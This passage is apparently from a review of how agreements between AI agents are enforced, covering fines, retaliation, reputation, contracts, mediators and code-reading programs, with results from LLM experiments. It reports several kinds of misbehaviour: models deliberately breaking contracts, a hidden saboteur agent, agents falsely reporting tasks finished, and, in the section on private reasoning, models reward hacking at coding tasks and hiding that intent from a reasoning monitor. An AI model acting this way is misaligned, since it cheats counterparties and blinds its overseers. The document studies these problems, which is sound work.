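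This experiment tests compliance with a regulation, not an agreement between agents. Penny had made no promises, and no trading partner lost anything when it broke the rule. The results are still relevant to agreements, because a seller's agent that reads about a late-delivery fine faces much the same calculation, but they are less direct evidence than a test of promises would be.

Some versions of the instructions also stated the size of the fine and described in words the chance that an audit would catch the company. The expected fines below use the researchers' own interpretation of those words as chances of 20%, 50% and 80%. The last three columns show how often the models complied when the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified vendors.

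| Fine | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | None mentioned | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | $480 | 34% | 48% | 100% |
| $4,800 | "possible" | $2,400 | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| $7,200 | "likely" | $5,760 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mentioning a small, unlikely fine reduced Gemini's compliance from 100% to 34%, and mentioning a large, likely one restored it. In Gary Becker's standard economic account of crime, a party complies when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from violation. This explains the recovery but not the initial fall, since even a small expected fine makes violation less attractive than no fine.

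Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall to a study of day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When the centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and stopped feeling that lateness was wrong. Gemini may likewise have treated the regulation as an order until the instructions put a price on ignoring it.

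But the fine may also have given Gemini new information. A law that mentions no penalty could carry any penalty, including prosecution. Breaking it looks safer once the instructions specify that the company risks only $2,400 and probably won't get caught. On this reading, Gemini's choices depended on the expected penalty all along, and its initial estimate was high. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the fine and the chance of detection always appeared together.

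Changing the name of the penalty might have helped decide between them, since a "charge" sounds more like a price than a "fine" does. With a neutral description of the regulation and a medium penalty, Gemini complied 64% of the time with a "fine" and 28% with a "charge", but 60% with a "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial as a "charge". With only about 25 runs for each word, this is weak evidence that the label matters.

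Unlike Gemini, nine of the twelve models still complied at least 84% of the time after the small fine appeared, when the regulation "requires" certified vendors. Five of them complied every time, whatever the fine.

Mentioning an actual fine affected compliance much more than mentioning a possible one. With the neutral description of the regulation and the small fine, Grok complied 8% of the time. When the employee added that the company's Austin office had just paid a fine for a similar order, Grok's compliance rose to 92%, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%.

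The message contained more than news of a punishment, so its effect may not show that punishing one agent can deter many others. The Austin office had paid $4,800, twice the fine in Penny's instructions, and the employee added that the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind. In another version, an audit had found that Austin used a certified vendor, and there was no fine. This version raised Grok's compliance to 60%, so some of the effect seems to come from learning that audits really happen, or that colleagues follow the rule.

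The principal could cancel nearly all of the fines' effect. When a procurement director's note told Penny to use whichever vendor made most sense, Grok, Gemini and Gemma chose an uncertified one every time, whatever the fine. A board policy of cutting costs weakened the fines almost as much. It allowed fines to count only when they were expected to exceed the cost of complying. The largest fine exceeded that cost by more than $3,000, so following the policy strictly would have meant buying from a certified vendor. Grok did so in 4% of runs, and Gemini and Gemma never did. A fine aimed at an agent may therefore achieve little if the agent's principal wants the rule broken, and an agent eager to please may choose a cheaper vendor even when the expected fine exceeds the savings.

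### Retaliation and exclusion

A fine needs an authority to collect it. Two agents that deal with each other directly may be able to sanction each other only by retaliating or refusing further business.

The clearest early test of retaliation for broken agreements used the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiating before each turn and then moving simultaneously. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents that were not language models. They gave the agents a simple protocol for agreeing on contracts about the next turn, such as a promise between two players not to attack each other. When the rules made contracts binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

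The researchers then made the contracts non-binding and added agents that broke them when it suited their plans. These deviators won almost three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts. So they programmed the other agents to retaliate against anyone who broke a contract with them. Once most players retaliated, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their contracts.

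The last experiment in the series let a deviator adapt to opponents that retaliate. The deviator ended up breaking agreements very rarely, as enforcement theory predicts when punishment outweighs most temptations, but it still kept a slight advantage. Kramár and colleagues also found that a population of retaliators is not completely stable if its members go on learning. Retaliation takes up moves that an agent could have used to win, so an agent that leaves it to others does a little better. If enough agents learn to do this, breaking agreements becomes advantageous again.

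Diplomacy also suits retaliation unusually well because all seven players stay in the game under the same names, and their moves are public, so anyone can compare them with the contract. In an online marketplace, an agent could break one agreement for profit and then leave.

Refusing to deal with a cheat is less of a burden than attacking it, and may even benefit the agent that refuses. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a known defector gets the worst payoff in the game, so it gains by dropping that partner if it can find a better one. The second-order problem then largely disappears, because the agents that impose the sanction also benefit from it.

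Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a system of this kind called RepuNet. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some public-spirited and some selfish, met in pairs. After each meeting, they rated themselves and their partner and decided whether to deal with that partner again. They could also gossip about a partner to other agents, who could then update their own ratings and cut their own links.

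In one of the three scenarios, the agents made real agreements. A trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment, and the investor decided whether to accept. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could divide it as agreed or keep more. The table gives the rate of cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Scenario | Full RepuNet | Without gossip | Gossip but no ratings | Neither |
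|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93% | 90% | 46% | 9% |
| Joining an energy-saving scheme | 85% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Investment agreement | 98% | 96% | 26% | 17% |

With the full RepuNet system, agents with good ratings formed a tight cluster and left the defectors isolated. The comparison with agents lacking RepuNet does not isolate the effect of exclusion, because it changed several things at once. Agents without RepuNet could not rate anyone, so they had no ratings to guide their choice of partner. They also did not have to describe their own reputation after each meeting, which may itself encourage a language model to behave well. Isolating the effect of exclusion would require agents that rate themselves and each other as before but cannot refuse a partner.

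Gossip added very little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive. Agents in a group of twenty learn who cheats by dealing with each other, but warnings from earlier victims would matter much more in a market with a million buyers, where a seller could cheat each buyer once and never meet them again. Agents that mostly pass on praise would be poor at giving such warnings.

Exclusion also treats breaches alike whatever their cause. A buyer that drops every seller who delivers late will lose both the seller whose agent misread "deadline" and the one that sold the servers to somebody else. The buyer may not care when replacements are plentiful, but when few companies sell the right machines, exclusion harms the buyer as well as the seller.

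### Whether a weak sanction is worse than none

If a small fine can reduce compliance, a marketplace might do better with no fine. Results from Okamoto and colleagues suggest that this depends on what the agent would have done without a fine. The table below shows compliance under three descriptions of the regulation. Each cell gives the level without a fine, then with the small fine that was unlikely to be imposed.

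| Model | "Requires" certified vendors | Neutral description | "Not mandatory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 34% | 40% → 10% | 4% → 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% → 100% | 60% → 8% | 0% → 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% → 93% | 93% → 40% | 3% → 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 96% → 96% | 0% → 74% |

When the instructions described the regulation as "not mandatory", most models ignored it without a fine, and the small fine raised compliance in ten of the twelve, though only slightly in some. When the description was neutral, many models complied without a fine, and the same fine lowered compliance in nine of the twelve. The first column gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers only added the fine. In the other two columns, they also reworded the rest of the description.

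A weak fine therefore seems most likely to do harm when an agent already treats its promise as binding, and to do some good when it does not. The selfish agents in *CoopEval* defected in every one-shot game, so a fine had no good behaviour to undermine. Norms may help explain why some agents keep their promises without a fine. Kolt describes a similar hope for law, based on H. L. A. Hart's idea of people who treat legal rules as standards for their own conduct and would follow them without any threat. The models that always bought from certified vendors when the regulation required it behaved as such people would.

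The models' behaviour was less robust than it looks, though. None of the twelve complied more than 9% of the time when the description was neutral, the fine was small and the employee said the order was urgent. Kolt also warns that researchers may struggle to distinguish an agent that accepts a rule from one that has learned to look as if it does.

A marketplace could try to avoid the price effect by making its fine too large to be worth paying. If the toner audit had a 20% chance of detecting the breach, the fine would have to exceed $12,000 to outweigh the saving of $2,400. Raising the chance to 80% would lower this threshold to $3,000.

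Another approach is to keep the price away from the agent. For models like Gemini, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount of the fine out of the instructions. The marketplace could still fine the company, which would then have a reason to instruct its agent to deliver on time without mentioning money. This puts the incentive on the party that owns the assets and the rule on the party that carries it out. It fails if the company is willing to pay the fine, or if the other side's agent mentions the amount during the negotiation. (When the parties write the penalty into their own contract, both agents will usually see it.)

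Whichever approach a marketplace prefers, it should test each model separately, because the same $2,400 fine made one model much less compliant and had no effect on another's compliance.

Large fines also fall on honest mistakes. The marketplace in the server sale needed a fine of about $13,900 to deter a $5,000 breach because it often failed to punish the breach. Suppose it charged the same fine for every late delivery. A seller whose agent misreads 2% of its deadlines would pay an average of $278 per sale in fines without trying to cheat. If the seller usually made a profit of $250 per sale, it would stop selling there. Distinguishing cheating from honest mistakes therefore matters more as fines get larger.

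## Contracts and mediators that make promises binding

A marketplace that fines a seller has to detect the breach and then collect the money. Two agents can avoid some of this work with a *commitment device*, an advance arrangement that makes breach unprofitable or impossible. They might sign a contract that moves money between them according to what they do, let a mediator act for both of them, or put money in escrow.

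### How a contract changes the payoffs

One agent proposes a rule for payments. If the other refuses, they play the original game. If the other accepts, both agents choose their actions, someone observes what they did, and someone transfers the money the rule requires.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agents agree that a lone defector must pay t to the cooperator. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If the other agent defects, an agent gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant choice when t exceeds 1. With t = 2, the payoffs are as follows.

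| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, no money moves, so the contract costs nothing when it works.

As with a fine, the payment has to be larger if the observer misses some breaches. If the observer catches a breach with probability p, the condition becomes pt > 1. At p = 0.4, a payment of 2 is therefore too small, and the agents would need one above 2.5. If the observer also accuses an agent that cooperated with probability f, and any accused agent pays t to the other, the condition becomes (p − f)t > 1. With p = 0.4 and f = 0.2, the payment has to exceed 5.

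Each agent can work out that it will get 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so both have a reason to accept. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is still an equilibrium for both to refuse and defect, since one agent's acceptance achieves nothing if the other refuses.

Acceptance ties the two agents' promises together, so neither has to pay unless the other is bound too. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that agents in the prisoner's dilemma will not cooperate if each can only commit to payments on its own, without the other's consent. Later models therefore require acceptance or let the agents build their commitments in small steps.

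### How a mediator works

A *mediator* here is a third party, usually a program, that makes the move for any agent that delegates to it. It does not settle disputes. The agents know its rule before they decide whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows one agent's payoffs under this rule.

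| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. An agent that does not delegate cannot exploit a partner that has, because the mediator will defect on the partner's behalf.

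A mediator needs no payments and does not have to check what the agents did, because it takes the actions itself. This works only for actions the agents can delegate, so a program can release a file or a payment for a seller's agent but cannot physically deliver servers.

Someone also has to write a good rule. Tewolde and colleagues had language models each propose one and then vote on the proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, the proposed rules made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate 80–89% of the time. Weaker models sometimes failed to use a good rule. GPT-4o, for example, could recognise that delegating was its dominant choice and still pick its move at random to "stay unpredictable".

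### Escrow and self-executing code

In escrow, a company or a program holds an asset and releases it when someone meets a condition. How much escrow achieves depends on whose asset is held. If the first buyer's payment is in escrow, the seller cannot take the money and keep the servers. But the seller can still sell them to the second buyer for $5,000 more, because the second buyer's payment more than replaces the one it gives up.

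To prevent this, the seller has to put down a deposit that goes to the first buyer if the seller breaks the agreement. The deposit is the payment t from the contract, collected in advance. If the marketplace can prove only 40% of such breaches, the deposit has to exceed $12,500. A deposit does not make breaches easier to observe. Someone still has to decide whether the servers arrived as promised, and contested cases need a dispute process.

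Code can enforce more of an agreement when the goods are digital. In *Agent TCP/IP*, Muttoni and Zhao (2025) propose a way for agents to license data to each other on a blockchain. The provider's agent sets the terms. The buyer's agent can ask for changes, and it accepts by creating a token that records the final terms. If the same transaction creates the token and delivers the data, either both happen or neither does, so neither agent can take what it wants without completing the exchange.

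The proposal's simplified sample code does not achieve this, because the provider collects the payment and the token before it sends the data. The licence also limits what the buyer may do with the data later, and code on a blockchain cannot detect a copy on the buyer's computer. Muttoni and Zhao allow for ordinary legal enforcement of such terms. Their paper presents a design and reports no tests, and it comes from a foundation that promotes the blockchain used.

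In *Agent Contracts* (2026), software automatically enforces limits on an agent's own resources, such as its budget, by stopping the agent if it violates its contract. This suits agents that operators create for a single task and then discard, since nobody could sanction them later.

### The theorem in "Get It in Writing"

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved that contracts can lead selfish agents to the highest possible total payoff in a broad class of games, including games with many rounds. The theorem has several conditions:

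- Every agent can see the full state of the game.
- Only one agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it.
- The contract can attach a payment to any combination of situation and actions.
- The payments can be as large as everything an agent could earn in the game. With at most 3 points a round and a weight of 0.8 on each later round, that is 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 points.

The proof relies on the proposer's selfishness. The other agents will veto any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can keep at most the total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract. It therefore wants the largest possible total, and it proposes payments that make any departure from the best plan unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest total is 4 and the other agent would get 1 without a contract, so the proposer can charge 1 for signing and end up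 with 3.

The outcome is efficient, but the proposer takes the entire gain. Letting several agents propose might be fairer, but then the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also seems to assume that agents will not veto a good contract just because they expect others to veto it.

Christoffersen and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning in five games, in groups of two, four and eight. The researchers designed the contracts, leaving the agents to choose only the size of the payment. In the game Cleanup, for example, agents eat apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river, and the contract paid agents for each piece they cleared.

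In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best outcome in groups of every size. Agents that trained separately did much worse, as did agents that could only give each other gifts. The game Cleanup was harder in larger groups, apparently because the agents had to learn what each contract was worth while also learning which one to propose. The researchers therefore had the agents play under random contracts for the first nine-tenths of training before learning to propose and accept them. In nearly all the more complex games, this method did at least as well as training a single controller to act for everyone.

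Another game shows how payments can make agreements possible when promises alone would not. An ambulance stuck behind a line of cars loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The drivers would never promise to make way without payment, because they would only lose by it, but the ambulance can pay them to do so.

In all these games the software changed the agents' rewards directly, so "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract", as Christoffersen and colleagues put it. The experiments tested whether agents could find good contracts, but not whether they would keep them.

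### Contracts between language models

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave similar contracts to agents running on GPT-4. The agents again chose only the amount, and code made the payments after each round. Contracts raised the group's total payoff from 60 to 84 in a public goods game and from 10.3 to 13.7 in Harvest, where apples grow back faster if agents leave more on the trees. The researchers also report a rise from 20 to 60 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in their sample prompt two cooperating players earn 20 each, or 40 in total. The figure of 60 either comes from a version with different payoffs or is a mistake.

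In the sample transcripts, GPT-4 did not always choose a large enough penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, it proposed a penalty of 15, which was more than the 10 an agent could gain by defecting. But in the public goods game, it suggested a $50 penalty for anyone who invested less than $100. The reported totals imply groups of five, in which a $100 investment returns $24 to the investor. An agent that invested nothing would save $76, so a $50 penalty would not deter it. In Harvest, GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to limits on picking apples and then paid penalties for exceeding them. They also did worse when they had more terms to choose.

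Later work has tested newer models. Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms and found that contracts and mediators were the most effective. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests further mechanisms in a simulated marketplace.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models negotiate their own contracts. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Two copies of the same model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they had to supply chips for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, players could only promise to do this, and on average they broke 32% of their promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to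 94% for a small Qwen model, though some players who broke promises may have run out of chips.

The researchers also tried three kinds of binding contract. In one, players agreed to give each other some of the points they earned for reaching the end. In the other two, they agreed to give each other chips for certain moves. With a contract in code, a judge model turned the negotiated terms into a list of squares, both players approved it, and code transferred a chip whenever a player entered a listed square. With a contract in natural language, the judge reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. The table compares the two chip contracts with promises alone, on boards where each player needed two chips from the other.

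| Arrangement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Non-binding promises only | 61% |
| Promises plus a contract in code | 79% |
| Promises plus a contract in natural language | 46% |

The natural-language contracts and the contracts in code both covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed between them each game, so coverage does not explain why the natural-language contracts failed. Players with a contract in code usually made further deals for the remaining squares. Those with a natural-language contract proposed half as many further deals, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason they didn't need it.

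The contracts in code were also harsh. A player that could not supply a chip it had committed scored zero for the whole game, even if it had only miscounted.

### Contracts that nobody executes

In these experiments, code or a judge carried out the contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave without either. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played the customer or the supplier in an eleven-week catering contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. The other party was a program that kept the contract until it saw the model break it.

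The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when playing the customer, and typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not noticeably reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

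The researchers told the models to maximise their own utility. Breach fell to between 3% and 13% of games when the researchers added an instruction not to break the contract first or told the models that they would deal with the other side again. The models earned less as a result.

Escrow would prevent GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach if the customer had to deposit the last payment before the last delivery. But making contracts binding also holds agents to bad bargains. When the models negotiated with each other, about 15% of their contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. The models also didn't add clauses for unexpected events, such as a shortfall in deliveries, unless prompted.

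### Situations that a contract does not cover

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not provide for every situation that could matter. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that incomplete contracts leave a loss that no realistic system of rules can remove. In their model, a contract has to give the same instruction in some different situations, and if the best action differs between them, that instruction will be wrong in at least one. Their *cooperation gap* is the expected difference between the best possible total payoff and the best that selfish agents would reach under the contract. They prove that this gap is above zero for every contract their assumptions allow.

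The result depends heavily on Huang and colleagues' assumption that, whatever the contract, there is some chance of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The gap follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the main question is when it holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

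It can fail in less ideal conditions too. Suppose on-time delivery normally costs the seller an extra $500, but $8,000 after a flood at the warehouse, and late delivery costs the buyer $3,000. The contract cannot mention floods because the buyer cannot verify them. If the seller has to pay the buyer $3,000 for being late, it will deliver on time in normal conditions and late after a flood. Both choices are the best available, because the seller knows about the flood and the payment makes it take the buyer's loss into account. Huang and colleagues' model excludes this solution by assuming that a contract creates the same game in every situation it cannot distinguish.

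Their argument is stronger for hidden effort than for lateness, which others can see even when they can't see its cause. In their example, two companies' agents build software together. A contract can stop either agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can see how hard the agents work, both may do the minimum.

Huang and colleagues recommend building agents that care about the total payoff as well as their own. Such an agent maximises

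own payoff + λ × total payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total payoff by 1. If the agent adds λ times the total to its own payoff, it cooperates once λ exceeds 1, which means it gives the other agent's payoff more than half the weight of its own. In simulations of a shared resource, language-model agents with such preferences did better than selfish ones under every contract arrangement tested.

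A selfish partner can exploit an agent like this, so Huang and colleagues also call for ways to certify that an agent is cooperative. The agent's principal may also object. A company, for example, may not want a purchasing agent that gives weight to its suppliers' profits, and Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first.

### Whether commitment devices count as enforcement

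The payment a contract requires for breach is a sanction in the narrow sense, because the party that breaks the agreement loses money. Unlike a marketplace's fine, it goes to the victim, and the party that pays it agreed to the amount beforehand. An agent may still treat the payment as a price for breach. This is useful when late delivery is the better choice, such as after a flood, but it is a problem if the payment is smaller than the buyer's loss.

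Delegation works differently, because an agent that has handed its move to a mediator cannot break its promise. The mediator does threaten to defect against any agent that stays out, but this penalises refusing to join rather than breaking an agreement. Downs would count the threat as enforcement because it makes defection less attractive, though it falls outside the narrower definition.

Mediators and payment rules handle honest mistakes differently. An agent that has delegated its move to a mediator cannot forget to make it, so the mediator prevents some involuntary breaches as well as deliberate ones. A payment rule usually charges for both alike. But a program that ships goods automatically will do so even after a flood, when both sides would rather wait, unless its rule lets them release each other from the agreement.

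Wyse and colleagues' results give some support to each theory. Adding a contract in code to non-binding promises raised the share of games that both players finished from 61% to 79%, as the enforcement theory would predict. But natural-language contracts were also binding, and players who had them did worse than players who had only promises. Players with a contract in code had approved an explicit list of squares, which probably made it easier to see what they still had to arrange. That advantage comes from clearer terms, which are the managerial theory's remedy, rather than from a stronger penalty.

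## Transparency through monitoring, reputation and readable code

A contract can make a late seller pay only if someone finds out that the seller was late. This information can help even if no payment follows, because a buyer that learns of a delay early can make other plans. Transparency between agents can reveal four things, each of which can help with or without a sanction.

| What others learn | Example in the server sale | Use without a sanction | Use before a sanction |
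|---|---|---|---|
| What a party did | The carrier's record of when the servers left | The buyer stops worrying, or both sides correct a slip in time | It proves the breach |
| What it did to others before | The seller's past deliveries | An honest seller can reassure a new buyer | Buyers know whom to avoid or ask for a deposit |
| What it intends | The seller's shipping schedule | The buyer can plan around the date and spot a misread deadline | The buyer can hold back payment before the breach happens |
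| How it decides | The agent's instructions or code | The buyer can see that a higher offer would not change the delivery | The buyer's agent can make its own cooperation depend on what it reads |

Without a sanction, the effect of information on cooperation depends on the game. In the trust game, the investor will invest if it has good evidence that its partner will share the returns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent defects even when it knows that its partner will cooperate. Reassurance helps there only if the agent is willing to keep its word but fears being the only one to do so.

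### Who notices a breach and who reports it

Treaties differ widely in how they obtain information about compliance. International inspectors visit nuclear sites, while most human rights treaties rely on governments' reports about themselves. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) explains such differences with two questions about the victims of a breach.

One factor is whether the victims of a violation can easily detect it. They can if the effect is apparent and they can tell who caused it. An exporter that meets a new import barrier can see both the barrier and who imposed it. Fishermen can see that a stock is shrinking but not whose boats took too much, and a secret weapons programme may have no visible effect until the first test.

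The other question is whether the victims' own government wants to protect them. The answers together predict who does the monitoring.

| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Trade: firms notice, and their governments file complaints | Nuclear weapons and IMF loans: the treaty organisation investigates |
| **Their government has little interest in protecting them** | Human rights: victims notice, and campaign groups publicise the abuse | Environment: campaign groups do much of the detecting and reporting |

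Governments have mixed incentives under environmental agreements, because they want their neighbours to pollute less but also want to spare their own industries the cost of complying. Campaign groups do some of the monitoring that governments don't. Greenpeace, for example, caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan.

Governments are poor at reporting on themselves. Dai cites a US survey of seven environmental treaties, in which only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990. By contrast, the International Labour Organization has received over 80% of reports in nearly every year of its existence. Workers and employers sit on the committee that reviews those reports, and they are likely to challenge a government that misreports.

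Dai's theory is about which monitoring arrangements states find worth paying for, not which ones catch the most breaches. It still suggests where agreements between agents will need outside monitoring. A buyer notices a late delivery at once and knows who promised it, so the marketplace can rely on buyers to detect these breaches. But it would have to test samples to catch a seller that ships slower machines, and keep records of each handover to trace a delay when several companies' agents handled the order.

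In the server sale, the closest counterpart to a victim's government may be the buyer's own agent, which has to complain on the buyer's behalf. If its instructions reward it for closing purchases, it has little reason to report that one went badly. The buying company therefore needs a delivery record that its agent cannot edit and a way to complain without going through the agent. Other breaches harm outsiders. If a buyer's agent passes licensed data to a third company, the data's owner may never find out, so an independent auditor would have to monitor for breaches, as Greenpeace does at sea.

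Complaining also takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to later buyers. Dai points out that victims have more reason to come forward when they can win redress for themselves, so a marketplace that refunds buyers who prove a breach will probably learn of more breaches.

Agents could report on themselves far more often than governments do, because a status message takes almost no effort to send. But an agent that reports a task as finished when a tool has failed will send false reports just as easily. For a delivery, a tracking record from the carrier's software is better evidence than a report from the seller's agent.

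None of this favours one theory of compliance over the other. As Dai puts it, "virtually all compliance mechanisms require some level of compliance information", whether the parties use it to punish a breach or to fix its cause.

### Knowing whom to trust

Information about a party's past conduct helps only if the other parties act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on such information. Five agents, representing organisations such as a company and a funding ministry, negotiated over a series of projects. A deal had to settle five issues with four options each, and passed if four of the five agents accepted it. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had to give reasons that suited the organisation it claimed to represent.

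The same five agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds. After each game, each agent gave every other agent a trust score between 0 and 1. These scores were the only information that carried over to the next game. The researchers compared several ways of producing the scores, such as applying a standard formula or letting the model choose its own criteria.

By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the method. But they did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without trust scores, unless the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table gives the share of games that ended in a deal when the models chose their own criteria for trust. The honest agents included one or two hard bargainers, which had instructions to hold out for more than their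 minimum.

| Model and number of hard bargainers | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Every game had at least seven deals that all four honest agents could have accepted and passed without the saboteur. Many of the failures were near misses, in which a hard bargainer rejected an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and the saboteur rejected it too. The deal could have passed with one rejection but not with two. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognised in its reasoning (0.8% of these cases) that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

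Two further tests suggest that the agents had good information but used it badly. When Sarker and colleagues kept the guidance but replaced the scores with random numbers, agreement did not rise significantly, so the guidance alone was not enough. They also gave Grok the scores it had formed without guidance and then added the guidance, which raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in games with one hard bargainer. Gemini's scores were more accurate than Grok's, but its votes often did not follow them when those votes decided a game.

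The study tests whether agents can reach agreements, not whether they keep them, and its saboteur did not adapt once detected. The problem may also be limited to certain models. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini reached deals in over 94% of games without any trust scores, though some of GPT's deals left an agent worse off than no deal. The results are a reason for marketplaces to attach a rule to a rating, such as requiring a deposit from any seller below a certain score, instead of relying on a buyer's agent to know what to do with the rating.

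### Plans and private reasoning

An agent can tell others what it intends, but the announcement doesn't commit it to anything unless something backs it up. Announcements are most useful when both sides want the same thing. If the seller's agent says that it will ship on the tenth and the buyer expected delivery by then, the message reveals that they read "deadline" differently while there is still time to resolve the difference. Announcements do much less to prevent deliberate breach. When Yao and colleagues showed two agents each other's projects, misunderstandings almost disappeared but broken agreements did not.

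An operator can also read the reasoning its agent writes before the agent acts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on models that cheat at coding tasks. A monitor that read the models' reasoning could detect the cheating. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A marketplace that fined agents for their private reasoning could create the same pressure if developers trained their models to avoid the fines.

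Companies also have good reasons to keep some intentions private. A seller whose agent reveals the lowest price it will accept will probably get only that price. Sharing a delivery schedule after the sale is much safer than sharing a bargaining plan before it.

### Programs that read each other's code

The threat of future defection can't sustain cooperation in a game that agents play only once. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that agents can still cooperate in such a game if they can read each other's code. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

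The simplest program that works, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two players who submit CliqueBot get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

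CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one player adding a comment to the code. The comment doesn't change how the program behaves, but the two programs are no longer identical, so both defect. Two companies would have to agree on every character of the code in advance.

An obvious fix is to run the other program and copy its move, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) explains. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move,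 and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects against this program gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The method is harder to extend to larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, each run may have to simulate two others. With a 5% chance of skipping the simulations, each run would start 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations would grow exponentially.

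Another repair is to have the program search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

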